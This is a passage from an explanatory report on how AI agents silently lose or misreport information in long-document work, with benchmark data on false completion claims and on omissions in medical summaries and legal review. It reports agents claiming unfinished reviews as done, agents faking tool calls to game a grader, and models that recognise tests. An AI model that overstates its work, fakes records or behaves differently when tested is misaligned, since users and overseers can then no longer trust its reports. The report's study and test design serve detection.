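Ko and colleagues found four ways in which this happens. An agent may assert without evidence that a condition holds, overlook evidence against it, repeat fruitless searches until it gives up and answers, or never address the condition. In a basic search agent, replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 36% to 39%, but also raised the underverified share from 63% to 76%.

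Giving that larger model a running list of which conditions had support cut the underverified share to 50% and raised accuracy to 51%. Forcing it to keep searching reduced the underverified share almost as much, to 53%, but accuracy reached only 41%. The extra searching mostly confirmed answers that were already right, whereas the list led the model to consider other candidates.

Newer agents stop early too. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients. Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that hadn't achieved all the required outcomes. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying an acceptable but inferior product from the first of 88 pages. Agents in this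 test often wrote that they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to succeed, so users could learn very little from the statement.

Some agents may use a poor rule for deciding when to stop. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, cites research in which models relied on superficial cues, such as the number of turns, instead of checking for a decisive fact.

How often agents falsely report success depends heavily on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in most customer-service tasks. The rate was only 3% in telephone support tasks in which the customer could also take actions, perhaps because the customer's own attempts revealed that the problem remained. Coding agents that explicitly reported a status claimed success in 76% of their failures.

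### What developers report

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports scores for "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

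In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model also invented facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

There are also signs of progress. *Section 4a*, a set of independent notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in important omissions, hallucinated inputs and misleading claims about the model's own actions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same notes, explains that a hallucinated input means Claude misrepresents its own context, for instance by inventing the content of a missing input. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Mythos Preview, but a developer can find large reductions in its own tests while rates in OverclaimBench remain high, because a model can become more honest on typical tasks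 and still overclaim on long, tedious ones.

### Why agents overstate their work

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish a finished review from a false claim of one, and may score either higher than an honest report with gaps. If this is the cause, agents should overclaim most when the work is laborious and hard for the grader to check, and less after training in which the grader compares reports with transcripts.

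OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. A model that learns to admit when a task is impossible may still not admit when it has left a feasible task half done.

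Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents had hacked systems at Hugging Face while trying to game a test, and METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. This shows that agents can tailor their records to a grader, though the setting was very different from an ordinary file review.

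Their other suggestion is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If every training task was short enough for the model to finish, it would always have done the work it reported as done, and it could have learned the goal of reporting the work as done instead of the goal of doing it. Such a model would report accurately on short tasks but start to overstate what it had done on longer ones.

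The finding that simpler folders didn't reliably produce overclaims fits this account, but it fits the reward account equally well, because an agent gains little from a false claim when the real work is quick. OpenAI's explanation of o3 counts against goal misgeneralisation, at least for that model, because o3's false claims occurred during training and earned rewards.

Overclaims may also come from careless summarising. An agent asked to review 240 proofs may write that it read them all because such reports normally include that statement, without checking its record of what it read. If carelessness is the cause, agents should sometimes claim too little as well as too much, and make other mistakes that don't make them look better. Reminding them which files they hadn't opened should correct most of the false claims.

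The miscounted tasks in Yang's collection and the reports that restated a faulty proof in its correct form both look like carelessness. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files is a less likely cause of these overclaims, because it would produce them mainly in reviews that were almost complete. An agent that writes a standard sentence regardless of its record would produce this pattern, as would one trained to appear successful.

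OverclaimBench can't show whether agents also claim too little, because it gives every run that touched all the files the same label, whatever the agent wrote. Yang's collection doesn't help either, because users seldom complain that an agent claimed too little.

Rewards for apparent success are the best supported of the three explanations, because a developer identified them in its own training. For the other models in OverclaimBench, that explanation is still an inference. The causes can also combine, since training that never penalises a careless summary will do little to prevent one.

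A simple experiment could help separate carelessness from training as the cause. Just before an agent writes its report, the harness would give it a list of the files it hasn't opened and no time to open them. If the agent then disclosed the gap, carelessness would be the more likely cause, and if it still claimed a complete review, training would be. The closest existing evidence comes from a test in which Ko and colleagues gave search agents a running list. The list cut the underverified share by 26.5 points for the basic agent with the larger model, but by less than a point for Tongyi DeepResearch, which had been trained for search with reinforcement learning. That difference hints at an effect of training, but model size may also contribute, because a smaller model maintained the list for Tongyi DeepResearch, and the basic agent with a model of that size improved by only 5 points.

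## Which tasks hide the loss, and what readers catch

When an agent can't reliably report what it has read, the lawyer has to judge its work from the answer alone. This works for some tasks. If the agent skips a page while adding up a client's payments, the total won't match the bank statement. But a contract summary that misses a page will probably read as well as one that covers the whole contract.

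### When the output would look the same

A task hides the loss when its output would look the same even if the model had missed part of the input. Whether anyone notices depends partly on who reads the output. The lawyer who negotiated the clause on page 260 will see that a list omits it, but a new colleague won't.

It is also a matter of degree, which Bayes' rule can express:

**odds of partial reading after seeing the output = odds before × P(output | partial reading) / P(output | full reading)**

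Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a partial reading is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If a partial reading produces as convincing a summary as a full one, the last fraction is 1, and the lawyer should still put the chance at 40% after reading the summary. Suppose instead that the model wrote a program, which passes its tests 90% of the time after a full reading and 15% after a partial one. The last fraction is then 1/6, so a pass changes the odds to 1 to 9 and lowers the chance of a partial reading to 10%.

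| Task | Effect of an unread part on the output |
|---|---|
| Summary | Some points are missing, but the length and style are normal |
| Exhaustive review | The list of problems is shorter, but nobody knows how long it should be |
| Extraction of every instance | The same |
| Extraction into fixed fields | A field is empty, or holds a value that a later page changed |
| Search that reports "nothing found" | None |
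| Comparison | A difference looks like agreement, or one document seems to lack a clause |
| Code with tests | A test fails, if one covers that part |
| Sum that must balance | The totals differ, unless two errors cancel out |
| Question with one known answer | The answer is visibly wrong |

Search tasks hide the loss most when the model reports finding nothing. A model that read all 300 pages of a file and a model that read none can both write "The file contains no clause on data breaches." Reading more would change that answer only if the file had such a clause.

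The way the lawyer words a request can make a loss easier to see. A list of termination clauses can have any length, but a table with one row for each of 100 contracts should have 100 rows, so a table with 93 is visibly short. A table with all 100 rows can still hide a loss within a contract. If a cell reads "no liability cap", the lawyer can't tell from the cell whether the model read that contract to the end.

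Tests and balance checks also miss some errors. A program can pass every test and still break an instruction that no test covers, as happened with the rule against using the internet. A balance check catches a missing payment but not one recorded under the wrong heading.

Researchers can measure how much an output depends on a passage. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to its own summary. A small drop suggests that the summary leaves the fact out. With the small model Falcon-7B, a version of this method that tries several alternatives scored 0.825 at spotting omissions, compared with 0.640 for the best method that looked only at the texts and 0.5 for chance. The lawyer can't use the *COVERAGE-TRACE* method because it needs the probabilities inside the model.

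### Accurate answers with missing parts

Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes MLCR (Medical Long Context Reasoning), a test on medical records that scores accuracy and completeness separately. The company wrote ten synthetic cases, each containing summaries of 50 to 150 medical documents and totaling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, or roughly 40 to 95 pages. The hardest questions require a synthesis of the whole record. One is how the assessment of a patient's suitability for surgery changed over four consultations with neurosurgeons, and why. An answer that skips the second consultation is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true.

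The testing company Artificial Analysis puts 60 of the hardest questions to each model three times, which makes 180 answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* listed these leaders:

| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Pass rate (complete and accurate) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

These are three different models, so the first two scores don't show that any one model is both that accurate and that incomplete. But GPT-6.2 Sol is not among the top three on pass rate, and the third-placed model passed 41.7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Sol passed at most that often. At least 57% of its answers therefore failed even though nothing in them contradicted the record. A claims assessor who checked each statement in those answers against the file would have found no mistake.

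Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite weakness. It passed 41.7% of the time, and about 23% of its answers were complete but still failed, presumably most of them because of a false claim.

The best figures for direct comparisons within one model are older. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* reported at the end of August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.7% on accuracy but 33.9% on completeness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% and 27.6%. Claude Opus 5's two scores were much closer, at 88.6% and 86.1%. Of the model configurations tested, 26 scored above 80% on accuracy, but only three did on completeness, all of them versions of Opus 5.

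Opus 5's best overall score was still only 59.4%. Two scores of 88.6% and 86.1% must overlap in at least 74.7% of answers, so the gap can't be fully explained by Wisedocs's point that a model can do well on both measures without doing so in the same answer. A length limit may account for much of the difference. Answers more than five times as long as the human reference failed before the judges saw them, and the longest was 75 times as long. If the limit did lower Opus 5's overall score, some of its completeness came from writing more than the test allowed.

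The August and November scores aren't comparable because both the judges and the rules changed in between. The judges are language models and need close supervision. The first rules allowed a missing detail to count as an inaccuracy. After Wisedocs separated omissions from inaccuracies and told the judges to rely on the source documents, agreement on accuracy between its Claude and GPT judges rose from 12.9% to 62.3% in a trial sample.

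Under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an answer is "incomplete" if it skips part of the question or contradicts the conclusion of the reference answer. Some of GPT-6.2 Sol's failures may therefore be wrong interpretations of correctly reported facts rather than omissions. The prompt also asks for one paragraph per part, which encourages models to leave things out.

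These scores also don't show that length caused the gaps. When Wisedocs mixed irrelevant forms into the records, accuracy fell only slightly. MLCR-AA is better evidence about the second and third conditions for silent failure than about the first. It shows that a current model can leave important things out of an answer that still passes a statement-by-statement check.

Outside medicine, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement in 33.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test on 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. Each task has about 13 requirements. If these were independent, a model that met 92% of them would complete about a third of the tasks, so the answers could be mostly right despite the low score. The score also doesn't distinguish missing statements from false ones.

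### Omissions and fabrications in summaries

Several medical studies count omissions and hallucinations separately. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. In another, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had an omission and 42% had a hallucination. Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations in the first study but only slightly more common in the second.

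Much of this variation comes from how people count. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. Because these percentages are shares of different texts, their ratio isn't the ratio of omissions to hallucinations. They also don't measure harm. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the doctors considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

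Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, show how much the standard for counting errors can change the result. They ran 142 consultations through three AI scribes, products that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they counted, compared with 54% to 86% in published audits of such tools. Their method was unusually strict because two models had to try to refute each suspected error before it counted. When one model reviewed a sample of the suspected errors again under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of them instead of 9.3%.

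The share of notes with an omission varies less between studies than error counts do. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In an earlier pilot, physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported omissions in 18% of them.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found the clearest sign that omissions grow with length. They had the open model Llama-3.3-70B summarise five kinds of medical text, then used GPT-5 to mark unsupported sentences in the summaries and important source sentences that the summaries left out.

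| Source | Sentences in source | Times shorter the summary is | Unsupported summary sentences | Source sentences important but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Consultations | 52.0 | 1.8 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Hospital stays | 115.3 | 6.7 | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 12.9 | 4.4% | 43.5% |
| Sets of discharge notes | 358.5 | 10.0 | 8.5% | 61.0% |

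The rate of unsupported sentences stays between 4% and 9%, while the rate of omissions is several times higher for the three longer kinds of text. Someone who checks only the statements in a summary would see similar quality in every row. But the longer texts were also shortened much more, and a summary a tenth as long as its source has to leave most of it out. GPT-5 was also clearly generous in judging what was important. Clinicians don't fully agree on this either. When two of them marked omissions in the same summaries, their agreement on an F1 scale from 0 to 1 was 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations.

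People omit things too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts made up 56% of the differences in the first collection. Clinicians may have left some of these facts out on purpose, and an omission is a loss only if the reader needed the fact.

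All these figures come from medicine. A lawyer who asks for every termination clause sets a clearer standard than a doctor who asks for a summary, so readers would disagree less about what counts as missing.

### Why a missing statement is harder to check

The lawyer can catch a false statement by looking in one place. If the answer lists eight clauses with page numbers, and each takes two minutes to look up, checking all eight takes 16 minutes. But to find out whether the answer missed a ninth, the lawyer has to read the other pages. At two minutes per page, reading the whole file takes ten hours.

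A few false statements take as much work to check as omissions. To check "No other supplier may terminate on thirty days' notice", someone has to read until they find a counterexample or reach the end of the file. Some omissions, though, are easy to find because the reader already has a list. If the lawyer has the names of all 100 suppliers, she can see in a minute which ones the table lacks.

A second model asked to check the text also has trouble catching omissions. Fox and colleagues made 495 pairs of clinical notes that were the same except for one flaw. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. Model judges received the transcript and scored both notes. A judge guessing at random would give the flawed note the lower score in 50% of pairs. Depending on how the researchers set them up, the model judges did so in 79% to 94% of the pairs with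 added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of those with an omission.

Rewording the question or letting the judges vote made little difference. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which turns a search for gaps into a series of look-ups. Even then, the better of two versions flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

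Repetition in the notes made omissions harder to detect. Almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so a note could lose the main record of a finding and still mention it in the conclusion. Both versions failed on such cases. Similarly, a contract summary could refer to "the extended notice period" without saying how long it is.

### What a spot check can find

The lawyer could compromise by reading a few pages at random. Suppose a model has skipped four important pages of a 200-page file, and the lawyer reads ten. The number of ways to choose ten pages that avoid all four, divided by the number of ways to choose any ten, gives the chance of missing them:

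**P(at least one skipped page) = 1 − C(196, 10) / C(200, 10) ≈ 19%**

So the check fails about four times in five. The lawyer would need to read 32 pages for a 50% chance of success, and 105 pages for a 95% chance.

These figures assume that a reader who lands on a skipped page always notices that its contents are missing from the answer. If the reader notices only half the time, the chance for ten pages drops from 19% to about 10%.

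A spot check detects large losses more reliably than small ones. If the model had skipped 50 of the 200 pages, a check of ten random pages would miss all 50 only about 5% of the time. But a reader who checks a skipped page can notice the loss only if that page contains something that belongs in the answer, and most pages of a contract contain no termination clause.

Losses often follow a pattern, so a lawyer can choose pages where they are likely. If a harness cuts off the end of a file, one question about the last page will probably reveal the cut, while ten random pages may all come from the part the model received. Amendments and annexes are also worth checking. With pages chosen this way, the lawyer can no longer use a simple calculation of the chance of catching a loss, and will still usually miss one scattered through the file.

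### How many errors reviewers find

To measure how many errors readers catch, researchers need to know which errors are there. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

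According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors. If those ranges apply to each of the four drafts, only five to seven physicians fixed a given error, and at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. Yet 75% of the participants said they found the drafts safe.

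Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in this experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They conclude that the weakness they measured in model judges may not extend to human reviewers. This counts against the idea that omissions are always harder to see. However, a reply to a patient is short, the patient's question is on the same screen, and a physician knows what the reply should contain. Someone reading a summary of 300 unfamiliar pages has none of these advantages.

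Bedi and colleagues tested how well clinicians detect omissions in medical summaries, in a preliminary study of 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When software marked source sentences that seemed important and missing, they found 60.3% themselves. Coverage, which appears to include omissions that the software marked but the clinicians didn't report, reached 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with the markings.

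The two experiments suggest that trained reviewers miss between half and three quarters of the errors in AI drafts, though the tasks were too different to say why one group did better. Readers with no reason to expect a problem may well miss more.

In the second experiment, marking particular sentences raised the clinicians' own detection by about ten points. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably help less, because it doesn't show readers where to look. Specific markings may be less useful for long documents, though. The software had to mark 62% to 72% of the source in the three longer kinds of text to keep the expected share of unmarked omissions below 15%, so a clinician checking the marked sentences would still have to read most of the source.

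Neither study tested whether fluent drafts, time pressure or earlier good drafts make reviewers miss more errors. All the reviewers were medical professionals, so the results show that expertise isn't enough to catch every error, but not how much it helps. In Biro's study, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, which could have made the physicians less careful. Testing this would take a second group that saw more faulty drafts.

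Fluency probably matters as well. Wisedocs noticed that Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, often passed an answer because its overall story was right, even when individual claims were wrong. The company had to instruct its judges to check each claim separately. People may read the same way, but Wisedocs observed this in a model.

### Trust, edits and errors that readers do catch

Surveys of users can count only the errors those users notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes described their own checking. 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly everything the scribe produced. About half considered the errors minor. A doctor who overlooks most errors might give the same answers as a doctor with an excellent scribe.

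Still, these doctors don't sound complacent, and studies of real use also suggest caution. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. A poor draft that a doctor ignores does no harm, so the rates from Biro's experiment may overstate the number of errors that reach patients. But edits are weak evidence that clinicians noticed errors. The AI drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing was probably trimming, and Biro's physicians sometimes edited a draft without removing its error.

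Readers do find errors when they have the source in front of them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rating summaries of simulated patient records found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. According to one AI summary, a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. A reviewer checked the full record and found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The reviewers also noticed a significant omission in one clinician-written summary. Nobody had planted these errors, so the study can't show how many others the reviewers missed.

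## Tests that reveal the gap

Researchers have built long-context tests with known answers since 2023, and the leading models now score close to 100% on some of the best-known ones. Those tests are much easier than finding every termination clause in a lawyer's file.

### From one needle to counting everything

In the single-needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the model answers a question about one planted sentence and can ignore everything else. A 20-token needle in the lawyer's 200,000 tokens has an evidence scope of 0.01%. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oolong* that you could solve such a test almost trivially by asking a model about each sentence separately. A perfect score shows that a model can find one fact, but it shows very little about what the model does with the other 299 pages.

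RULER, from 2024, adds other tasks, such as tracking variables and finding the most common words in a long list. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, found that GPT-5.4 scored between 93% and 95% at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. But eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tasks, so the average can stay high even when a model does very badly on another task. Sandlund also trained a small model that reads a document in pieces and never holds more than 8,000 tokens at once. At 320,000 tokens it averaged 86%, with perfect scores on all eight needle tasks and 18% on the common-words task.

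MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) uses needles that resemble the surrounding text. The model reads a long invented conversation with several nearly identical requests, such as for poems on the same topic, and has to reproduce, say, the second poem. Google and OpenAI each have a version. On OpenAI's, with eight needles, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million, according to OpenAI's autumn 2026 announcement of the model. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are the best scores at any reasoning setting, so a user on a lower setting may get worse results.

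Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.0% on Google's version at 128,000 tokens, compared with 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the company's 128,000-token figures as cumulative, which presumably means they include shorter inputs. If so, the score at the full 128,000 tokens could be lower.

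Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems about right for retrieval but not for counting.

Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG to test whether models can combine information from a whole text. The synthetic half gives the model a long series of short texts, each with a date and a user number. The model has to classify them and then answer questions that depend on nearly every line, such as which category is most common or how the mix changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans of the show have counted the dice rolls and spells by hand.

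Most of the models tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Supplying the category of every short text raised scores by only 1 to 11 points, so the models could judge the individual texts but had trouble collecting and counting them.

Sandlund ran GPT-5.4 on the synthetic half at the same lengths as RULER, and its score fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000. The figures are rough because there were only 30 questions at each length, but the same model showed no decline on RULER. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens when given the text directly.

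MRCR is the only test listed under long context in either the GPT-6 Astra announcement or the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. A law firm relying on those pages would know that the models can find the second of several poems in a long text, but not whether they can count the termination clauses in a contract.

### What the scores leave out

Even OOLONG gives a model no credit for saying that it can't answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible, and got 52.8% of those right, or 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 therefore scores less than half as high as GPT-5, even though it gave wrong answers to only 15% of all the questions, compared with 46% for GPT-5.

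The lower score is partly deserved, because an assistant that declines two thirds of its work isn't much use either. But a single score doesn't show whether the model counted wrong or admitted that it couldn't count. OOLONG gives 0.75 of a point for a count that is off by one and nothing for a refusal. In Sandlund's runs, random guessing would have scored between 16% and 23%. A developer who trains a model to do well on a test like this therefore has a reason to make it guess.

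Low scores also include obvious failures. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens because it used up its output limit on reasoning.

The retrieval tests don't measure completeness because the right answer is a single passage, which the model either finds or misses. They can't produce a partial answer like the lawyer's list, which was accurate but included only eight of the twelve clauses.

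The tests also put instructions where a model is least likely to lose them. Bertsch and colleagues gave the instructions at both the start and the end of the input, following OpenAI's advice, and put the question last. In practice, a lawyer might say "don't alter the originals" only once, at nine in the morning. Testing whether a model still follows such an instruction later takes a long session and a constraint that appears only in the conversation, as in the compaction experiments.

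### Designs that expose a silent loss

The experiments in earlier sections used several designs that do better, though none is enough alone.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Same task at several lengths | Whether quality falls as the input grows | The cause, if a longer text also means more work |
| Relevant text moved to other positions | Whether position matters, and where a harness cuts a file | Losses that don't depend on position |
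| Planted defects | The share of known items that the answer misses | How the model handles other kinds of defect |
| Coverage computed from logs | Which text reached the model | Whether that text affected the answer |
| Completeness scored apart from accuracy | Omissions behind a set of true statements | Whether the missing text ever arrived |
| Reports compared with the record of work | Overclaims and undisclosed gaps | Mistakes in the parts the agent did read |

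Combining tests can trace a loss to its source. If the log shows that a missed clause did reach the model, the tester can shorten the file or move the clause and try again. If the model finds everything up to page 165 and nothing after it, the harness has probably cut the file there. Misses scattered through the file suggest a problem in the model or in a search step.

Planted items, however, may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A clause in a different style from the rest of the contract could stand out, for example. Pham and colleagues took care to avoid this when they planted false statements in a collection of memos for one of their tasks. They matched the memos in length, worded the same kind of fact in several ways, and made sure that no false statement looked wrong by itself. Where planting is impractical, testers can have a model make reversible edits and then undo them,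 which requires no answer key but measures only editing.

All six designs examine only the model's output, so they can measure the first two factors in the formula for silent failure but not the third, whether the reader notices. Measuring that requires an experiment with people, such as the one that gave physicians faulty drafts.

### Judges and suspicious models

Scoring free text by hand is slow, so testers often use another model as the judge. If the judge reads a whole 300-page file to decide whether an answer is complete, it may overlook the same clause on page 260 that the first model missed and give the answer full marks. If each model misses 20% of clauses independently, both miss the same clause 4% of the time. If the same clauses are hard for both, that figure can reach 20%, and the judge then catches none of the first model's omissions. Running the judge eight times, as Smyth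 and colleagues did for OverclaimBench, measures its consistency but won't reveal an error it makes every time.

The best remedy is to design the test so that the judge doesn't have to read the long text. A tester who planted the clauses can give the judge the answer and one line of the answer key at a time, and ask, for example, whether the answer includes the clause on page 260. If the answer is a list of reference numbers, software can score it without a judge. For more open-ended questions, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions. Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna classify 2,400 reasoning traces and compared a small subset with human labels, which matched the model's 85% to 96% of the time.

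A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In safety evaluations, Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.7 Flash "observant enough to correctly assess when it is in a testing environment". The company doesn't report whether this changes how the model reads a document. If it does, the model would most likely read more carefully and disclose more during a test, and the test would understate the degradation in everyday use. Testers can lower the risk by using real documents and the wording their staff normally use. They can also run a few old jobs whose correct answers they know. A model that does clearly better on the planted files than on comparable old jobs may have recognised the test.

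### Testing the harness with the model

OpenAI's 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn unfamiliar environments, depended on the harness. Willison notes that the model got that score with OpenAI's own harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long sessions. With the default harness, the model scored 62.7% and cost more to run.

LongHarness Bench, released in September 2026, measures the same kind of difference on long texts. Pham and colleagues wrote four tasks, each with roughly 65,000 to 130,000 tokens of material:

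- find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a query;
- find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts established elsewhere;
- follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records;
- find the pairs among 200 programs that do the same thing, without knowing how many pairs there are.

They ran five models on these tasks, first with the text in the context window and then in four harnesses. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents that work with files and scripts. RLM splits the text and passes the pieces to further model calls. ReAct used embedding-based search tools. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were exactly correct.

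| Harness | People | Memos | Calculation | Program pairs | Average | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 44 | 94 | 44 | 60.0 | $0.82 |
| mini-swe-agent | 42 | 100 | 88 | 42 | 68.0 | $0.82 |
| RLM | 44 | 92 | 76 | 2 | 53.5 | $4.30 |
| ReAct | 32 | 6 | 82 | 52 | 43.0 | $1.93 |
| OpenCode | 56 | 10 | 96 | 0 | 40.5 | $2.90 |

On the memos, GPT-5.6 Sol's score ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the agent framework it ran in. With mini-swe-agent, it collected the facts in a table and wrote a script to check every claim against the others. With OpenCode, it often reread the memos or had separate model calls audit parts of them. With ReAct, it searched for related memos, which doesn't help much when a contradiction appears only after combining two other memos. A firm could see a perfect score when testing one product, then buy another built on the same model that almost never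 gets the full list.

No harness was best on every task. The one that solved the memo task lowered the score for finding people from 58% to 42%. Weaker models generally gained more. Qwen3.8-27B got nothing right without a harness and averaged 38.5% with OpenCode. On OOLONG, all four harnesses helped GPT-5.6 Sol, and mini-swe-agent raised its score from 64% to 86%, so an easier test like this one would have hidden most of the harm.

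An answer with 14 of the 15 memos counts as a failure. If an agent found each memo independently 83% of the time and raised no false alarms, it would find all 15 only 6% of the time, so ReAct could have scored its 6% while finding most of the memos. The failures also include false alarms and runs that exhausted their budget of 3 million tokens. A user would probably notice an exhausted budget. Pham and colleagues didn't score whether agents disclosed their failures, so LongHarness Bench measures the loss but not how much of it is silent.

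### A small test for one organisation

An organisation can measure silent loss in the product it uses. For example, the lawyer's firm could measure how often its assistant misses clauses that let a supplier terminate a contract if the client changes ownership.

The firm prepares 20 bundles of supplier agreements, each bundle about 20 pages long, and checks that they contain no such clause. It then plants three in each bundle, one in each third, and varies the exact page. To make a long version of each bundle, it inserts other checked agreements between the originals until the file has 300 pages, keeping the planted clauses in the same thirds. That makes 40 files, with 60 planted clauses at each length. Someone uploads each file to a new chat and asks for every clause of this kind, in the words the firm would normally use.

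Each clause then counts as found, missed with disclosure, or missed silently. If the missed clause is on page 260, "I read pages 1 to 210" counts as disclosure. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't count, because it appears whether or not anything is missing.

**silent-miss rate = clauses missed without disclosure / clauses planted**

Here are some invented results:

| | 20 pages | 300 pages |
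|---|---|---|
| Found | 57 | 42 |
| Missed with disclosure | 1 | 3 |
| Missed silently | 2 | 15 |
| Silent-miss rate | 3% | 25% |

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats the 60 clauses as separate trials:

**25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 25% ± 11 points**

This is too narrow, because the three clauses in a bundle aren't independent. They share one upload, one search and one answer, so if the assistant gives up early it may lose all three. The document is the safer unit. Suppose 12 of the long bundles had no silent misses, three had one, three had two, and two had all three. The silent-miss rates of the individual bundles then have a standard deviation of 0.357, and the interval is

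**25% ± 2.09 × 0.357 / √20 = 25% ± 17 points**

The multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96 because there are only 20 documents. The true rate for files like these could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, and even 8% would matter to a firm that promises a complete list.

With this much clustering, the 60 clauses carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. Planting six clauses in each bundle would raise that figure only to about 33, while planting three in each of 40 bundles would raise it to about 60. Extra effort should therefore go into adding bundles.

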